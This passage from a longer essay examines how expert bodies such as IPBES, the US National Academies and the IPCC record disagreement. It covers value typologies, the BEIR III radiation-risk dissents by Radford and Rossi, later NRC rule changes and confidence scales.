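Montana notes that Bolivia's delegation did much to shape the right-hand column. The arrangement lets a government accept a box that includes its own vocabulary, even if it dislikes the words beside it. Montana quotes the researchers Maud Borie and Mike Hulme, who called the framework "a solution to create an agreement out of disagreement".

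Listing the terms side by side wrongly suggests that they mean the same thing. Someone who regards a river as a relative and someone who regards it as an ecosystem may disagree about whether anyone is entitled to dam it. *Enabling the IPBES conceptual framework to work across knowledge boundaries* (2018) criticises the framework for relying too heavily on words that each group can interpret in its own way, for forcing a consensus, and for neglecting what the groups need in order to work together. The right-hand column also puts every tradition outside science into one category, though these traditions may differ from each other as much as they differ from science.

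### "Ecosystem services" or "nature's contributions to people"

The term "ecosystem services" is part of IPBES's full name, but governments disagreed about it from the start. The founding document of April 2012 defines ecosystem services as "the benefits that people obtain from ecosystems". The definition is in square brackets, which United Nations negotiators use to mark wording they have not agreed on, and the brackets remain in the version published by IPBES (2020).

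People who favour the term want governments to count benefits they would otherwise treat as free. A forest that holds back floods has no price, so a finance ministry may give it no weight until someone estimates what the flood protection is worth.

Critics object that "service" implies a provider and a customer. *Why does Faithful Epistemic Representation Matter for Management Practices* reports the concern that cultures which value nature for itself may find it offensive to treat nature as an unpaid service provider that never gave its consent. According to *Assumptions in ecosystem service assessments*, critics also think the word comes from an economic and Western way of thinking and leaves out heritage, identity and stewardship. They add that the people who benefit think of places and landscapes, not "ecosystems".

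IPBES adopted a different term, "nature's contributions to people", which the ecologist Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended in *Science* in 2018. Contributions can be harmful as well as helpful, so they include disease and crop pests. Assessors can use general categories, such as pollination, that work anywhere, or start from the categories that people in a particular place use. *Framing natural assets for advancing sustainability research* describes the general approach as similar in spirit to ecosystem services. It describes the local approach as the addition, because that approach allows for relationships with nature other than drawing benefits from a stock.

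Supporters of the older term replied that little of this was new. Robert Costanza, Rudolf de Groot and others wrote to *Science* that ecosystem services *are* nature's contributions to people. They had a point, since the bracketed definition of 2012 already lists "aesthetic enjoyment and spiritual fulfilment" among the services. A second vocabulary could also confuse officials who had only recently learned the first. Other critics thought IPBES had changed too little. *Working the boundary* (Wiegleb and Bruns 2022) cites several studies suggesting that a market-oriented and utilitarian view of biodiversity may still dominate there.

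The two camps could agree on how many fish a mangrove forest shelters, how much storm damage it prevents and how many pilgrims visit it. They disagree mostly about which questions to ask in the next forest, where an assessor who starts from "services" may never ask about pilgrims. Offering two approaches under one heading is reasonable, because an assessor can use both in the same forest without contradiction.

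### Sorting the values of nature

In July 2022 governments approved the summary of an assessment devoted entirely to the ways in which nature matters to people. In it, Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues (2022), in *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment regarding the diverse conceptualization*, separate several things that people call "values". Broad values are general principles such as justice. Specific values are judgements about why nature matters in a particular situation, and there are three kinds:

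- *Instrumental* values treat nature as a means to something people want.
- *Intrinsic* values belong to nature regardless of people.
- *Relational* values lie in the relationship itself, as with care for a place or a sense of belonging to it.

Indicators then express values in money, in physical units or in social and cultural terms.

The typology also distinguishes four "life frames", or ways people see themselves in relation to nature. The summary illustrates them with a river.

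| Life frame | What matters about the river |
|---|---|
| Living *from* nature | The fish that people eat |
| Living *with* nature | The fish, which have a right to thrive whatever people need |
| Living *in* nature | The landscape, as part of people's identity and sense of place |
| Living *as* nature | The river itself, as something sacred or a member of the family |

Pascual and colleagues add that no frame is inherently better than another and that one person can hold several.

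This typology includes "ecosystem services" as a phrase that people often associate with instrumental values. Costanza's side could fairly object, since their list included spiritual fulfilment from the beginning. Whoever draws up a typology can include a rival's idea in a narrower form than the rival would accept.

Some of the categories also hide disagreements. *Why nature matters*, a literature review for the assessment, built a core definition of each kind of value from its most frequent meanings, so rarer meanings had less influence. The review acknowledges that the boundaries are fuzzy. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2023), a journal article based on the assessment, notes that many philosophers define intrinsic value without reference to anyone's well-being, whereas economists tend to connect it partly with the well-being of the person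 doing the valuing, so both groups can use the category "intrinsic" and mean different things.

### What valuation studies measure

The assessment also examined how researchers find out what nature is worth to people. It identified about 79,000 valuation studies, about 48,000 of which gave a location. From these it drew a sample published between 2010 and 2020, covering all the IPBES regions, and reviewed 1,163 studies in depth.

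| What the studies did | Share |
|---|---|
| Assessed instrumental values | 74% |
| Treated people as living *from* nature | 41% |
| Considered more than one life frame | Under 10% |
| Involved the people affected in some way | 44% |
| Involved them at every step | 1% |
| Kept different values separate and discussed them in parallel | Under 1% |

These figures support the complaint that research concentrates on nature's usefulness. They also show how little experience anyone has with the method IPBES recommends for the hardest cases. Pascual and colleagues call values comparable if they share a unit, as when a cost-benefit analysis puts everything in money. Values in different units may still be compatible, for example if analysts can overlay them on a map. Some values are neither comparable nor compatible. A mine may bring jobs and destroy a sacred site, and for those who worship there,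 no number of jobs makes up for the site. IPBES recommends considering such values in parallel, through respectful discussion with the people affected, but fewer than one study in a hundred had done this.

The 2023 article offers Chilika Lagoon in India as an example of a decision that considered several kinds of value. Fish farming and construction had damaged the lagoon, and in 1993 it went onto an international register of wetlands in trouble. It came off in 2001, after a restoration that took account of income, biodiversity and the fishers' ties to the place, including their relationship with the local dolphins. The example is a good one, but the restoration came two decades before the typology, so it is not evidence that having the typology leads to better decisions.

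The same summary uses a list for a different kind of disagreement, about how to reach a sustainable economy. It includes "green economy", "degrowth", "Earth stewardship" and "nature protection" among the possible pathways, and says they all rest on a need to rebalance the values behind decisions. Yet supporters of a green economy generally expect that economies can keep growing while the damage to nature falls. Supporters of degrowth expect that the damage will not fall far enough unless rich economies produce and consume less. These are rival forecasts, like those of the two engineers, and a government that follows the wrong one will lose time while more species die out. The list lets governments accept both pathways but includes no way to find out which forecast is right.

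Even so, being listed can matter to people whose ideas have little standing. *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment*, the International Institute for Sustainable Development's report on the 2026 session, records the hope that mentioning ideas such as degrowth and "inclusive wealth" could help to legitimise them.

### Who chooses the categories

A view usually gets into a typology because one of the participating experts argues for it, so the choice of experts matters. Governments nominate most of them. Under IPBES's procedures, no more than 20% of the selected experts should be nominees of scientific organisations and other stakeholders. A panel of experts makes the selection and tries to balance regions, disciplines and gender. Montana points out that this process is itself a typology. In 2015 IPBES classified candidates by gender, by five world regions, by who had nominated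 them and by nine kinds of expertise, including "Indigenous and Local Knowledge".

Choosing participants by category can guarantee each category a seat, but it can't ensure that the person chosen speaks for the others in it. Montana thinks one natural scientist may represent a broad range of natural science fairly well, because natural scientists build on shared results. The social sciences and indigenous traditions contain many approaches that lack this common base. Pascual and colleagues themselves warn that describing indigenous practices in the terms of Western science risks misrepresenting them.

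Governments then make the final decision on the summary, though senior authors attend to say whether a proposed change fits the science. According to IPBES's guide for authors, the authors afterwards edit the chapters to match the approved summary. Comparing the summary with the chapters may therefore not show everything the plenary changed.

People who use a typology don't have to use all of it. Montana warned in 2017 that negotiators might pick a single item, and the evidence since then suggests that many do. Pascual and colleagues conclude that policy still favours the values that markets reflect, and that fewer than 5% of published valuation studies report any influence on a decision. The true share is probably higher, because researchers often publish before anyone decides and don't check later whether their study had an effect. But officials also have practical reasons to choose one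 item. For example, statisticians who follow the international standard for ecosystem accounts value services at the equivalent of market prices because they need to compare countries and years.

Governments have accepted the idea of plural values in some diplomatic texts. Their December 2022 global biodiversity agreement calls for the "full integration of biodiversity and its multiple values" into policy and planning. A government can endorse that phrase without deciding what to do when the values conflict.

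### A critique from inside IPBES

In December 2024 governments approved an assessment of "transformative change", a fundamental shift in views, structures and practices that would address the underlying causes of biodiversity loss. In July 2026 thirteen experts who had worked on it, including Turnhout and Bridgewater, published a critique titled *Knowing and unknowing transformative change*. They argue that natural science and "positivist" research dominated the evidence, and that the assessment process did too little to correct the imbalance. By positivist they mean research that treats facts as existing independently of the people who study them.

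Their study combines the gaps that the assessment's chapters had identified, keyword searches of OpenAlex (a research database), and the thirteen experts' account of the process. About 15% of the literature on nature and the environment dealt with conservation, policy, management or governance. About 10% used ideas of nature from beyond the natural sciences, and about 5% used ideas related to transformative change. A search for work on the underlying causes of biodiversity loss returned 1,600 results, but experts found that only 61 of them addressed such causes. Much of the rest was about direct causes such as changes in land use. Among studies of who drives transformative change, about 30% mentioned business or the scientific community, 12% mentioned local communities and 2.1% mentioned Indigenous Peoples.

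These searches support the claim about natural science better than the claim about positivism, because keywords show what a paper is about but not what its authors believe about knowledge. An economist who runs a statistical analysis of conservation policy falls within the 15% but may be as positivist as a chemist. Turnhout and colleagues also don't say what share of the literature would be enough. They rely on their own observations to claim that positivism dominates within the assessment, and thirteen colleagues who share a complaint are not a random sample of the participants.

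Surveys from the earlier values assessment found a different pattern. Mäkinen-Rostedt, Hakkarainen and colleagues (2023), in *Engaging diverse experts in the global science-policy interface*, surveyed its 96 experts before their meetings in 2018, 2019 and 2021, and 74 answered at least once. They sorted the answers into four outlooks on knowledge, of which the one closest to positivism was the smallest, with 18 of 102 responses. Among people who answered more than once, 59% moved to a different outlook, but their views of the assessment's purpose hardly changed. Only about a quarter of the experts answered the last survey, and the assessment had recruited unusually many social scientists. Still, the imbalance that Turnhout and colleagues describe may depend partly on who joins each assessment.

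Their best evidence is a dispute over a database of case studies. The database presented each case as an example of transformative change, usually because experts who knew the case judged it to be one, and often without wider discussion. Some colleagues objected that whether a change counts as transformative depends on the theory and on whose account of events one accepts. They proposed recording competing interpretations, or at least the assumptions behind each judgement. Neither proposal succeeded, and the database presents its examples as settled facts.

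A typology might have helped with the first proposal, since a case could have had a column for each interpretation. It would have been less useful to the critics who questioned whether IPBES should have a database of examples at all, because a list of interpretations has no natural place for doubts about collecting the examples.

Some of the experts wanted early discussions with farmers, artists and social movements, but others in IPBES strongly discouraged this as incompatible with its procedures. They also discouraged a long discussion of the assessment's methodological limits, for fear of undermining the assessment. Turnhout and colleagues give IPBES credit for holding three dialogues with holders of indigenous and local knowledge and for appointing more social scientists than comparable assessments did. They write that they do not wish to undermine the assessment's conclusions.

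They do want IPBES to rethink its reliance on consensus, and cite the latest *Global Environment Outlook*, the United Nations' broad report on the environment, for which governments could not agree on a summary. IPBES has avoided this so far, partly because lists make agreement easier. But this puts members who disagree with the list itself at a disadvantage. The thirteen experts had no right to attach a dissent to the assessment, so they published their objections in a journal a year and a half after governments had approved the document.

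## Agreed reports and signed dissents at the US National Academies

The National Academies have printed committee members' dissents inside the disputed reports, so a member who rejects the agreed text need not look for a journal, as the thirteen IPBES experts did. Members rarely write dissents, and the way a committee works gives them several reasons to settle instead.

### How a committee reaches agreement

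A committee collects evidence in public but deliberates in private. One member often drafts a chapter alone, and the others argue over it, because the whole committee is responsible for every chapter. The guides that EPA reprinted tell members to strive for consensus, "but not at the cost of substantially weakening their analyses and conclusions". They add that explaining a disagreement may be more useful in the long run than agreeing on conclusions too limited to help anyone. Most committees still end up unanimous.

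The draft then goes to outside experts, who stay anonymous to the committee until publication. Under the National Academies' current guidelines, staff send it out only when every author is satisfied with its form and content. The reviewers judge whether the evidence and arguments are sound, not whether they agree with the findings. According to the National Academy of Engineering, the committee must respond to their comments but need not accept them. One or two outside experts, called monitors, decide whether the responses are adequate. Every author must approve the revised draft, and the sponsor has no chance to suggest changes.

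Review can help a minority view, since a reviewer who favours a rival model can press the committee to explain why it rejected that model. But reviewers see only what the committee has written, so they will probably miss an argument that members dropped to keep a colleague's agreement. Readers cannot look for it later either, because the National Academies keep drafts and review documents confidential after publication, under their *Principles and practices that guide our work*. The published report may therefore not show whether the committee agreed from the start or bargained for a year.

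A consensus report also "represents the position of the National Academies on the statement of task", according to a notice in the Academies' *Optimizing the Process for Establishing the Dietary Guidelines for Americans* (2017). A dissenter therefore disagrees with the institution as well as with the other members.

### The rules for dissent

The fullest public rules on dissent are in the Academies' older review guidelines, which EPA reprinted. Under these rules, the committee should deal openly with disagreements in the report itself and treat a dissent as a last resort. A dissent may be up to 5,000 words long and goes in an appendix, which the introduction and the table of contents must mention. It may not misrepresent the majority, contain inaccuracies or go beyond the study's charge. The chair of the Academies' Report Review Committee settles any question about whether material in it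 is appropriate. Reviewers can comment on the dissent, but its author does not have to reply formally.

Dissents must stay within the committee's charge, so a dissenter cannot challenge the question the committee was asked. This restriction matters most for disagreements about framing. The seepage engineer could not argue for sealing the foundation in either a dissent or a chapter of the report.

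Neither the current review guidelines nor the engineering academy's account of the process mentions dissent. Both say that every member must approve the final draft. Members may well still have the right to dissent, but a new committee member who read only those two documents would not learn of it.

Good counts of dissents are hard to find. In a 2011 National Review article, the economist John Lott reported two dissents in 236 reports over ten years. Lott was not a neutral source, because the committee he was writing about had criticised his research. The 236 also cannot be all the Academies' reports, since they were producing 200 to 300 a year in the mid-2000s. But the low rate fits other evidence. Dang notes that the US National Institutes of Health ran consensus panels on medical questions from 1977 to 2013, explicitly allowed minority statements, and received three in more than 160 reports.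 Mervis also described a minority report as rare when covering a badly split 15-member Academies panel on laboratory animals in *Animal Testing Dispute Splits NAS Panel*.

Dissents can be rare even when committee members disagree. Lott claimed that people who refuse to sign are not invited back, which would discourage dissent, but gave no figures. Members may also get enough changes to the text that they no longer need to dissent, which is partly what the process is for.

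Lott's article was about a 2005 report on firearms and violence. The committee had concluded that existing research could not show whether laws letting people carry concealed guns affect crime, partly because the estimates changed when analysts altered their statistical models. The political scientist James Q. Wilson accepted this for every other crime but thought the evidence did show that the laws reduce murder. The National Academies' *Committee Response to Wilson's Dissent*, in the same volume, stresses that Wilson agreed with everything else, so readers can see how far the disagreement extends. Most disputes are harder to contain. The Academies' best-known split, in a report on radiation and cancer, affected the report's main numbers.

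### Three curves through the same data

In the autumn of 1976 the EPA asked the Academies to update a 1972 report on the health effects of low doses of radiation. The Committee on the Biological Effects of Ionizing Radiations did the work. Its report, *The Effects on Populations of Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (1980), was issued by the National Research Council, the Academies' operating arm, and is usually called BEIR III. The contract required the committee to consider recent theories about the shape of the curve linking dose to effect, and to give numerical estimates of risk. So this statement of task, unlike the one for the imaginary dam, called for considering rival models.

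The committee had little direct evidence about low doses. Cancers caused by radiation look like any others, so researchers can only count how many more an exposed group develops than an unexposed one. The main group studied was survivors of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, whose extra cancers were plain at high doses and hard to detect at low ones. Suppose, in the committee's example, that 1,000 exposed people and 1,000 unexposed people are enough to detect the effect of 1 gray, a unit of absorbed dose equal to 100 of the rads used in 1980. If the effect is proportional to the dose, detecting it at 0.1 gray takes 100,000 people in each group, and at 0.01 gray it takes 10 million.

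The committee therefore had to measure the risk at high doses and choose a curve to extrapolate from there towards zero dose. In the formulas below, *R* is the extra risk of cancer, *D* is the dose, and *a* and *b* are constants that analysts fit to the data.

- Linear: *R* = *aD*. A single track of radiation through a cell can do the damage that starts a cancer, so half the dose carries half the risk.
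- Quadratic: *R* = *bD*². Two separate injuries have to combine. The chance of getting both falls with the square of the dose, so half the dose carries a quarter of the risk.
- Linear-quadratic: *R* = *aD* + *bD*². Sometimes one track causes both injuries, and sometimes two tracks cause one each.

All three models can match the same measurement at a high dose. If the risk at 1 gray is set to 1, then *a* = 1 in the linear model and *b* = 1 in the quadratic model. If the two terms of the linear-quadratic model are equal at 1 gray, both constants are ½. The linear-quadratic risk at 0.01 gray is then ½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.0001 = 0.00505, or about 1/200.

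| Dose | Linear | Linear-quadratic | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gray | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 gray | 1/10 | about 1/18 | 1/100 |
| 0.01 gray | 1/100 | about 1/200 | 1/10,000 |

A CT scan of the abdomen gives a patient a dose of roughly 0.01 gray. Suppose a dose of 1 gray raised each person's chance of dying from cancer by 5 percentage points. If a million people each received 0.01 gray, the linear model would predict 500 extra deaths, the linear-quadratic model about 250 and the quadratic model 5. These differences would greatly affect a decision about how much to spend on shielding, and better measurements at 1 gray would not help to choose between the models.

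### A report that the Academies had to withdraw

The committee's first chair, Arthur Upton, left for the National Cancer Institute in 1977, and the epidemiologist Edward Radford replaced him. In May 1979 the Academies released a version of the report whose cancer estimates relied on the linear model. Radford believed that the members working on cancer had agreed to use it. A significant number of committee members objected that the cancer chapter did not reflect the full range of their views, and the Academies stopped distributing the report.

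Seven members then rewrote the cancer chapter, with Jacob Fabrikant leading the discussions. The seven did not include Radford or the radiation physicist Harald Rossi, who would become the other dissenter. The whole committee reviewed the new text, and the Academies sent it to the EPA in July 1980. The preferred estimates now came from the linear-quadratic model, with estimates from the linear and quadratic models beside them.

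The committee also had to guess how many cancers would appear after its data ended, since many of the survivors were still alive. An absolute-risk projection assumes that radiation adds the same number of cancers each year, while a relative-risk projection assumes that it multiplies the natural cancer rate, which rises steeply with age. The table gives the committee's estimates of extra cancer deaths if a million people each received 0.1 gray at once. About 163,800 of them would die of cancer even without the radiation.

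| Model | Absolute-risk projection | Relative-risk projection |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,671 | 5,014 |
| Linear-quadratic | 766 | 2,255 |
| Quadratic | 95 | 276 |

The highest estimate is more than 50 times the lowest. The choice of curve accounts for a factor of about 18, and the choice of projection for a factor of 3. The curves differ more than they do in the worked example because the committee did not make them meet at 1 gray. For cancers other than leukaemia and bone cancer, its linear and quadratic curves cross at about 1.9 gray.

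The committee printed no estimates for single doses below 0.1 gray because some members thought the uncertainty was too great. This was cautious, but the table therefore omits the doses at which the choice of model matters most. At 0.01 gray, with the absolute-risk projection, the committee's linear curve would give about 170 deaths per million and its quadratic curve about one.

Philip Handler, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, explained the three sets of estimates in a letter to the EPA. He wrote that the agency could use the linear estimates if social values called for a conservative approach. If it wanted the scientists' best judgement, it could use the linear-quadratic ones, and "other considerations" might lead it to the quadratic ones. Handler also wrote that the Academies had delayed the report to avoid "the false impression of a clear consensus where none exists".

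The letter reported the split openly, but it presented a choice between models partly as a choice between values. A cautious agency may reasonably plan for the worse case, but that does not make the linear model more likely to be right. To weigh the consequences of being wrong, the EPA also needed some idea of how probable each model was, which the letter did not provide.

### Why Radford and Rossi dissented

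In 1980 the Academies did not review or edit dissents, so Radford and Rossi could write what they liked. Radford's statement fills 28 pages and Rossi's fills six.

Radford objected that the committee had abandoned its own rule of relying mainly on studies of people. There were about 50 such studies, and Radford thought most of them gave similar risks when analysts used a straight line to compare them. Much of the support for the linear-quadratic curve came from studies of animals and cells. Laboratory animals come from inbred strains, so they tend to respond alike, whereas people vary. If some people are especially sensitive, low doses will do more harm per unit of dose than high doses, because at high doses most of the sensitive people already have cancer. The committee had also taken the shape of its curve from the leukaemia data and applied it to other cancers, which develop much more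 slowly.

Radford also attacked the physics behind the curved models. Rossi and Albrecht Kellerer had developed a theory in which radiation does lasting damage when two small injuries occur close together in a cell. The theory's predictions depend on how close the injuries must be. Radford cited calculations by the biophysicist Dudley Goodhead, in which a distance of about 0.001 millimetres makes the two terms of the linear-quadratic curve equal at 0.3 to 1 gray, depending on the radiation. If the distance is 0.0004 millimetres, which Radford thought more likely, the terms are equal only at about 4 gray. In that case Rossi's own theory would support using a straight line up to 2 gray.

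The committee believed that the Hiroshima bomb had given survivors a substantial dose of neutrons, which do much more damage per unit of dose than gamma rays, while people in Nagasaki had received almost only gamma rays. Rossi found no extra cancer deaths in Nagasaki below an air dose of about 3 gray, and concluded that neutrons had caused nearly all the low-dose cancers in Hiroshima. The cancer risk from gamma rays and X-rays, the kinds of radiation that matter for most patients and nuclear workers, would then follow the quadratic curve.

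Radford answered that Rossi's graph was not adjusted for age, although the survivors in Nagasaki were younger. The low slope in Nagasaki also depended heavily on a single data point at about 1.2 gray. Radford warned too that the physicists' estimates of the doses were accurate only to within about 30%, so a consistent error could greatly distort any conclusion about neutrons.

Rossi also objected to printing the linear estimates at all, predicting that regulators would adopt the highest figures out of prudence. The EPA later used a linear model in its radiation rules, although it might have done so whatever the committee printed.

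The physicist Edward Webster wrote a third statement, which two other members supported, though he did not call it a dissent. Unlike the two dissents, it revealed that the committee had raised the constants in all three models above the values that best fitted the survivors' deaths. The committee did this because some members did not believe what the fitted values implied about neutrons and about the balance between leukaemia and other cancers. Webster calculated that the increase multiplied the linear estimate for cancers other than leukaemia by about 2.5, and the quadratic one by about 3.9.

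The quadratic row in the table was therefore not Rossi's estimate, and Rossi wrote that the most plausible risk was lower than any figure in the report. The committee treated the linear model as an upper limit and the quadratic model as a lower one. Radford also rejected this, because sensitive people could make the true risk at low doses higher than the linear model predicts. Both dissenters thought the truth might lie outside the range that was supposed to span their views. Without their signed statements, readers would have taken the table for a fair summary of the dispute.

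The members of the BEIR III committee had the same studies but disagreed about whether animal experiments should shape an estimate for people, and whether records of cancer cases were as reliable as records of deaths. They therefore disagreed over evidence as well as over the model. Fabrikant, the member who led the redrafting, was only partly right when he maintained in a March 1980 conference paper, *The BEIR-III Report and Its Implications for Radiation Protection*, that the dispute was about assumptions and interpretation, not data.

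### What later evidence did to the three models

The dissents were useful partly because they named facts that researchers could check. In 1986 physicists completed a new reconstruction of the bomb doses that greatly reduced the estimated neutron dose in Hiroshima. Neutrons could no longer explain most of the difference between the cities, so Rossi's case for the quadratic model lost its main support. Radford had calculated that only about a third of the eventual extra cancers had appeared by 1974, and the survivors were developing more cancers as they aged.

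The next Academies report on the subject, BEIR V (1990), used a linear model for most cancers and a linear-quadratic one for leukaemia. It estimated that a single dose of 0.1 gray would kill about 8,000 people in a million, well above the highest figure in BEIR III. BEIR VII (2006) gave about 5,700, assuming that low doses do somewhat less harm per unit than a straight line from the high-dose data would imply. These later estimates also depend on assumptions about how cancer rates change with age. Still, the models and both dissents that the EPA had in 1980 did not include the figure its advisers would prefer ten years later.

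In March 2005 the French Academy of Sciences and National Academy of Medicine published a joint report that rejected the linear model for low doses, particularly those below about 0.01 gray. Cells can repair damage or destroy themselves, and the French academies argued that these defences work better when radiation has damaged only a few cells. They also cited animal experiments in which low doses did no harm or even reduced cancers. The BEIR VII committee considered the same defences and found too little evidence for a safe threshold. It gave weight to studies of children whose mothers had X-rays during pregnancy, in which doses of about 0.01 gray seemed to increase childhood cancer.

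In 1980 one volume contained the rival arguments, in the words of the people who held them. In 2005 the French and American academies each published their own conclusion and their own description of the other side's evidence. This resembles the glyphosate dispute, and no rule required the academies to write a joint account of where they differed.

Larger studies have since strengthened the case for the linear model. In 2023 Richardson and colleagues reported in the *BMJ* on about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. Deaths from solid cancers (all cancers except blood cancers) rose by about 52% per gray, and the slope was, if anything, steeper below 0.1 gray. Smoking and other habits could still distort the result, but a quadratic curve would predict almost no effect below 0.1 gray.

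### The 2025 order on the linear model

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that no radiation dose is completely safe. The order also covered the rule that plants, hospitals and laboratories must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). According to the American Institute of Physics, the order criticised the model as lacking a "sound scientific basis".

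The commission had recently considered the same question. In 2015 it received three petitions to drop the linear model. The petitioners argued mainly that low doses are good for people. The commission refused the petitions in 2021 because it judged the evidence not compelling and found that no authoritative advisory body supported regulating on that basis.

In July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a new proposal that, according to AIP, keeps the linear model but removes the ALARA rule. Facilities would instead follow steps that become stricter as doses approach the limits, which stay the same for workers and the public (NRC, 2026). In the proposed rule, the NRC describes the methods behind its standards as sound and blames the way people have applied them. It says licensees have cut very low doses "without a reasonable stopping point", at a cost out of proportion to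 the benefit. The commission expects the changes to save the industry about $9.5 million a year.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that the commission had confirmed the science while discarding the rule that follows from it. The group has a point, because on the linear model every reduction in dose prevents some cancers, but the model does not imply that every reduction is worth its cost. The commission already publishes a value for avoiding a unit of dose, and a rule directing licensees to stop spending at that value would be consistent with the linear model. The proposal therefore concerns costs more than the science that divided Radford and Rossi.

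Brumfiel (2026) reported in late August, in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, that the commission was still preparing to make the change. Public comments closed on 31 August, and according to AIP the commission planned to issue its final rules in November. The Department of Energy, which regulates its own reactors, had already dropped ALARA.

### One agreed text or several opinions

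The EPA had to set standards and could not apply three curves at once. If the committee cannot choose a model, agency staff who know less about radiation will have to, and they may choose for convenience. An industry that disliked the cost of shielding could quote Rossi, a campaign against nuclear power could quote Radford, and both would be citing the National Academies. Dang considers a related worry, that minority reports will give fringe views an official platform. A committee whose members must defend their views to colleagues offers some protection against this, but one stubborn member can still get as much attention as the other 20.

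The argument for publishing disagreement is strongest when agreement would remove information. Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues made this argument in *Science* in 2007, using the IPCC's latest projections of sea-level rise. The IPCC's authors disagreed most about how much faster the polar ice sheets might slide into the sea. According to Dang, they left that contribution out to reach a consensus, and the projection proved too low. The IPCC did warn in its summary that its range of 18 to 59 centimetres excluded faster ice flow, which it suggested might add another 10 to 20 centimetres, but planners could easily use the range without the warning.

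Agreement can also become a goal in itself. The philosopher John Beatty studied an Academies panel of geneticists who had to recommend a radiation limit in 1956, and who weighed an accurate account of their differences against the authority that a common position would give them. In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore argue that a group's conclusion deserves trust because of the quality of the discussion behind it, and that a serious minority improves that discussion. They propose that members accept a position as the group's own while the group reports how far they personally agree with it.

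BEIR III came close to this kind of agreement. According to Handler, the members agreed that the text treated each interpretation fairly, whatever model they preferred, although Radford and Rossi could not endorse it. Agreeing that a text is fair is easier than agreeing on a curve, and more honest than leaving the disagreement out. But somebody still has to write the text, and in 1980 seven members wrote the new chapter without either dissenter. If Rossi had checked the quadratic estimates before publication, the table might have shown his own figures.

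The possibility of dissent may also improve the majority's work. Dang quotes Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who found that a strong dissent led the author of the Supreme Court's majority opinion to refine and clarify it. The right to dissent can improve the work even if nobody uses it. The Many Smiles Collaboration, a group of 21 laboratories, tested whether making a facial expression changes a person's mood. It recruited believers and sceptics and promised to publish dissents with the results. Nobody wrote one, and the organisers reported that the promise had made people more confident about taking part.

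### Does visible disagreement reduce trust?

Committees often fear that the public will stop listening if experts disagree in print, and experiments give this fear some support. Dang cites Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen (2014), who found that even modest scientific dissent reduced support for environmental policy. In a 2020 review of experiments on several kinds of scientific uncertainty, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that disagreement among experts tended to have negative effects on people's attitudes, while error ranges and probabilities tended to have positive effects or none.

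Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, in which a total of 5,780 people read a fact such as an unemployment figure, with or without a statement of how uncertain it was. A numerical range lowered trust only slightly, and a vague verbal warning lowered it more. A committee can therefore publish a range without losing much trust, but a range hides disagreement between models.

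Announcing agreement also seems to have little benefit. In 2022 Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination, in which researchers told some people that scientists agree. This raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 71st percentile, but it raised their own belief in the facts by only 0.12 standard deviations, enough to reach about the 55th. Nearly all experts do agree on these topics. A committee that claimed a false consensus could expect no larger effect, and would risk the split coming out later, as it did in 1979.

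These experiments mostly use short messages, and their participants are members of the public. The EPA's staff had hundreds of pages and a professional duty to read them, so they may have reacted differently to two signed dissents. Even so, the way a committee presents disagreement could mislead careful readers. In a 2016 study by the psychologist Derek Koehler, participants saw how many experts took each side of an issue. Those who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which most experts agreed from issues on which they were split. BEIR III printed long statements from both extremes, and Handler's letter to the EPA gave no numbers for the rest of the committee. He wrote that "many" members preferred the linear-quadratic model and that "others" preferred one of the alternatives.

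## Confidence ratings and what they do with rival models

In his letter about BEIR III, Philip Handler described the split on the committee with the words "many" and "others", which every reader at the EPA could interpret differently. The IPCC, IPBES and Cochrane instead give their authors standard phrases with published definitions. A confidence rating such as "medium confidence" is short enough to put beside a finding in a summary, so it reaches ministers who read only the summary. But each scale combines several judgements into one phrase, and a minister can't always tell the reason for the doubt from the phrase.

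### The IPCC's two scales

IPCC authors follow the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high", which are not probabilities. Confidence should rise with both evidence and agreement, but there is no fixed conversion, so two teams may choose different levels for the same combination.

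The second scale, likelihood, does express probability. Authors use it when they have enough information to estimate a number and, usually, high confidence in the finding.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

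When two well-tested models give opposite answers, the evidence is robust but agreement is low. The rules let authors assign a confidence level "when possible" in such cases, and they will probably choose low or medium. A handful of studies that everyone interprets the same way provides limited evidence with high agreement, and can also be rated low or medium.

The guidance has a better option when scientists poorly understand the processes behind a quantity. Authors should then give the terms for evidence and agreement instead of a confidence level. If the quantity could be either positive or negative, they should describe the evidence for each sign. In the 2007 assessment, the working group on cutting emissions used only the terms for evidence and agreement, so its readers could at least distinguish a dispute from a lack of studies.

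Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate the uncertainty that comes from rival models, or "competing conceptual frameworks", and suggest that authors write down their own views before the group discusses a finding. They also advise authors to present low-confidence findings only in areas of major concern. This keeps summaries short but may leave out some disputed findings.

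Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed IPCC authors for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* and found that their confidence increased more with the strength of the evidence than with the degree of agreement. A claim on which two well-studied models disagree might therefore get a higher confidence rating than a little-studied claim that nobody disputes.

### Four boxes at IPBES

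IPBES has a separate term for plentiful evidence that conflicts. CSIRO's *IPBES four-box model* notes that the IPBES scale adapts one that Richard Moss and Stephen Schneider proposed to IPCC authors in 2000. The older scale called this category "competing explanations".

| Evidence | Agreement | IPBES term | Term in 2000 |
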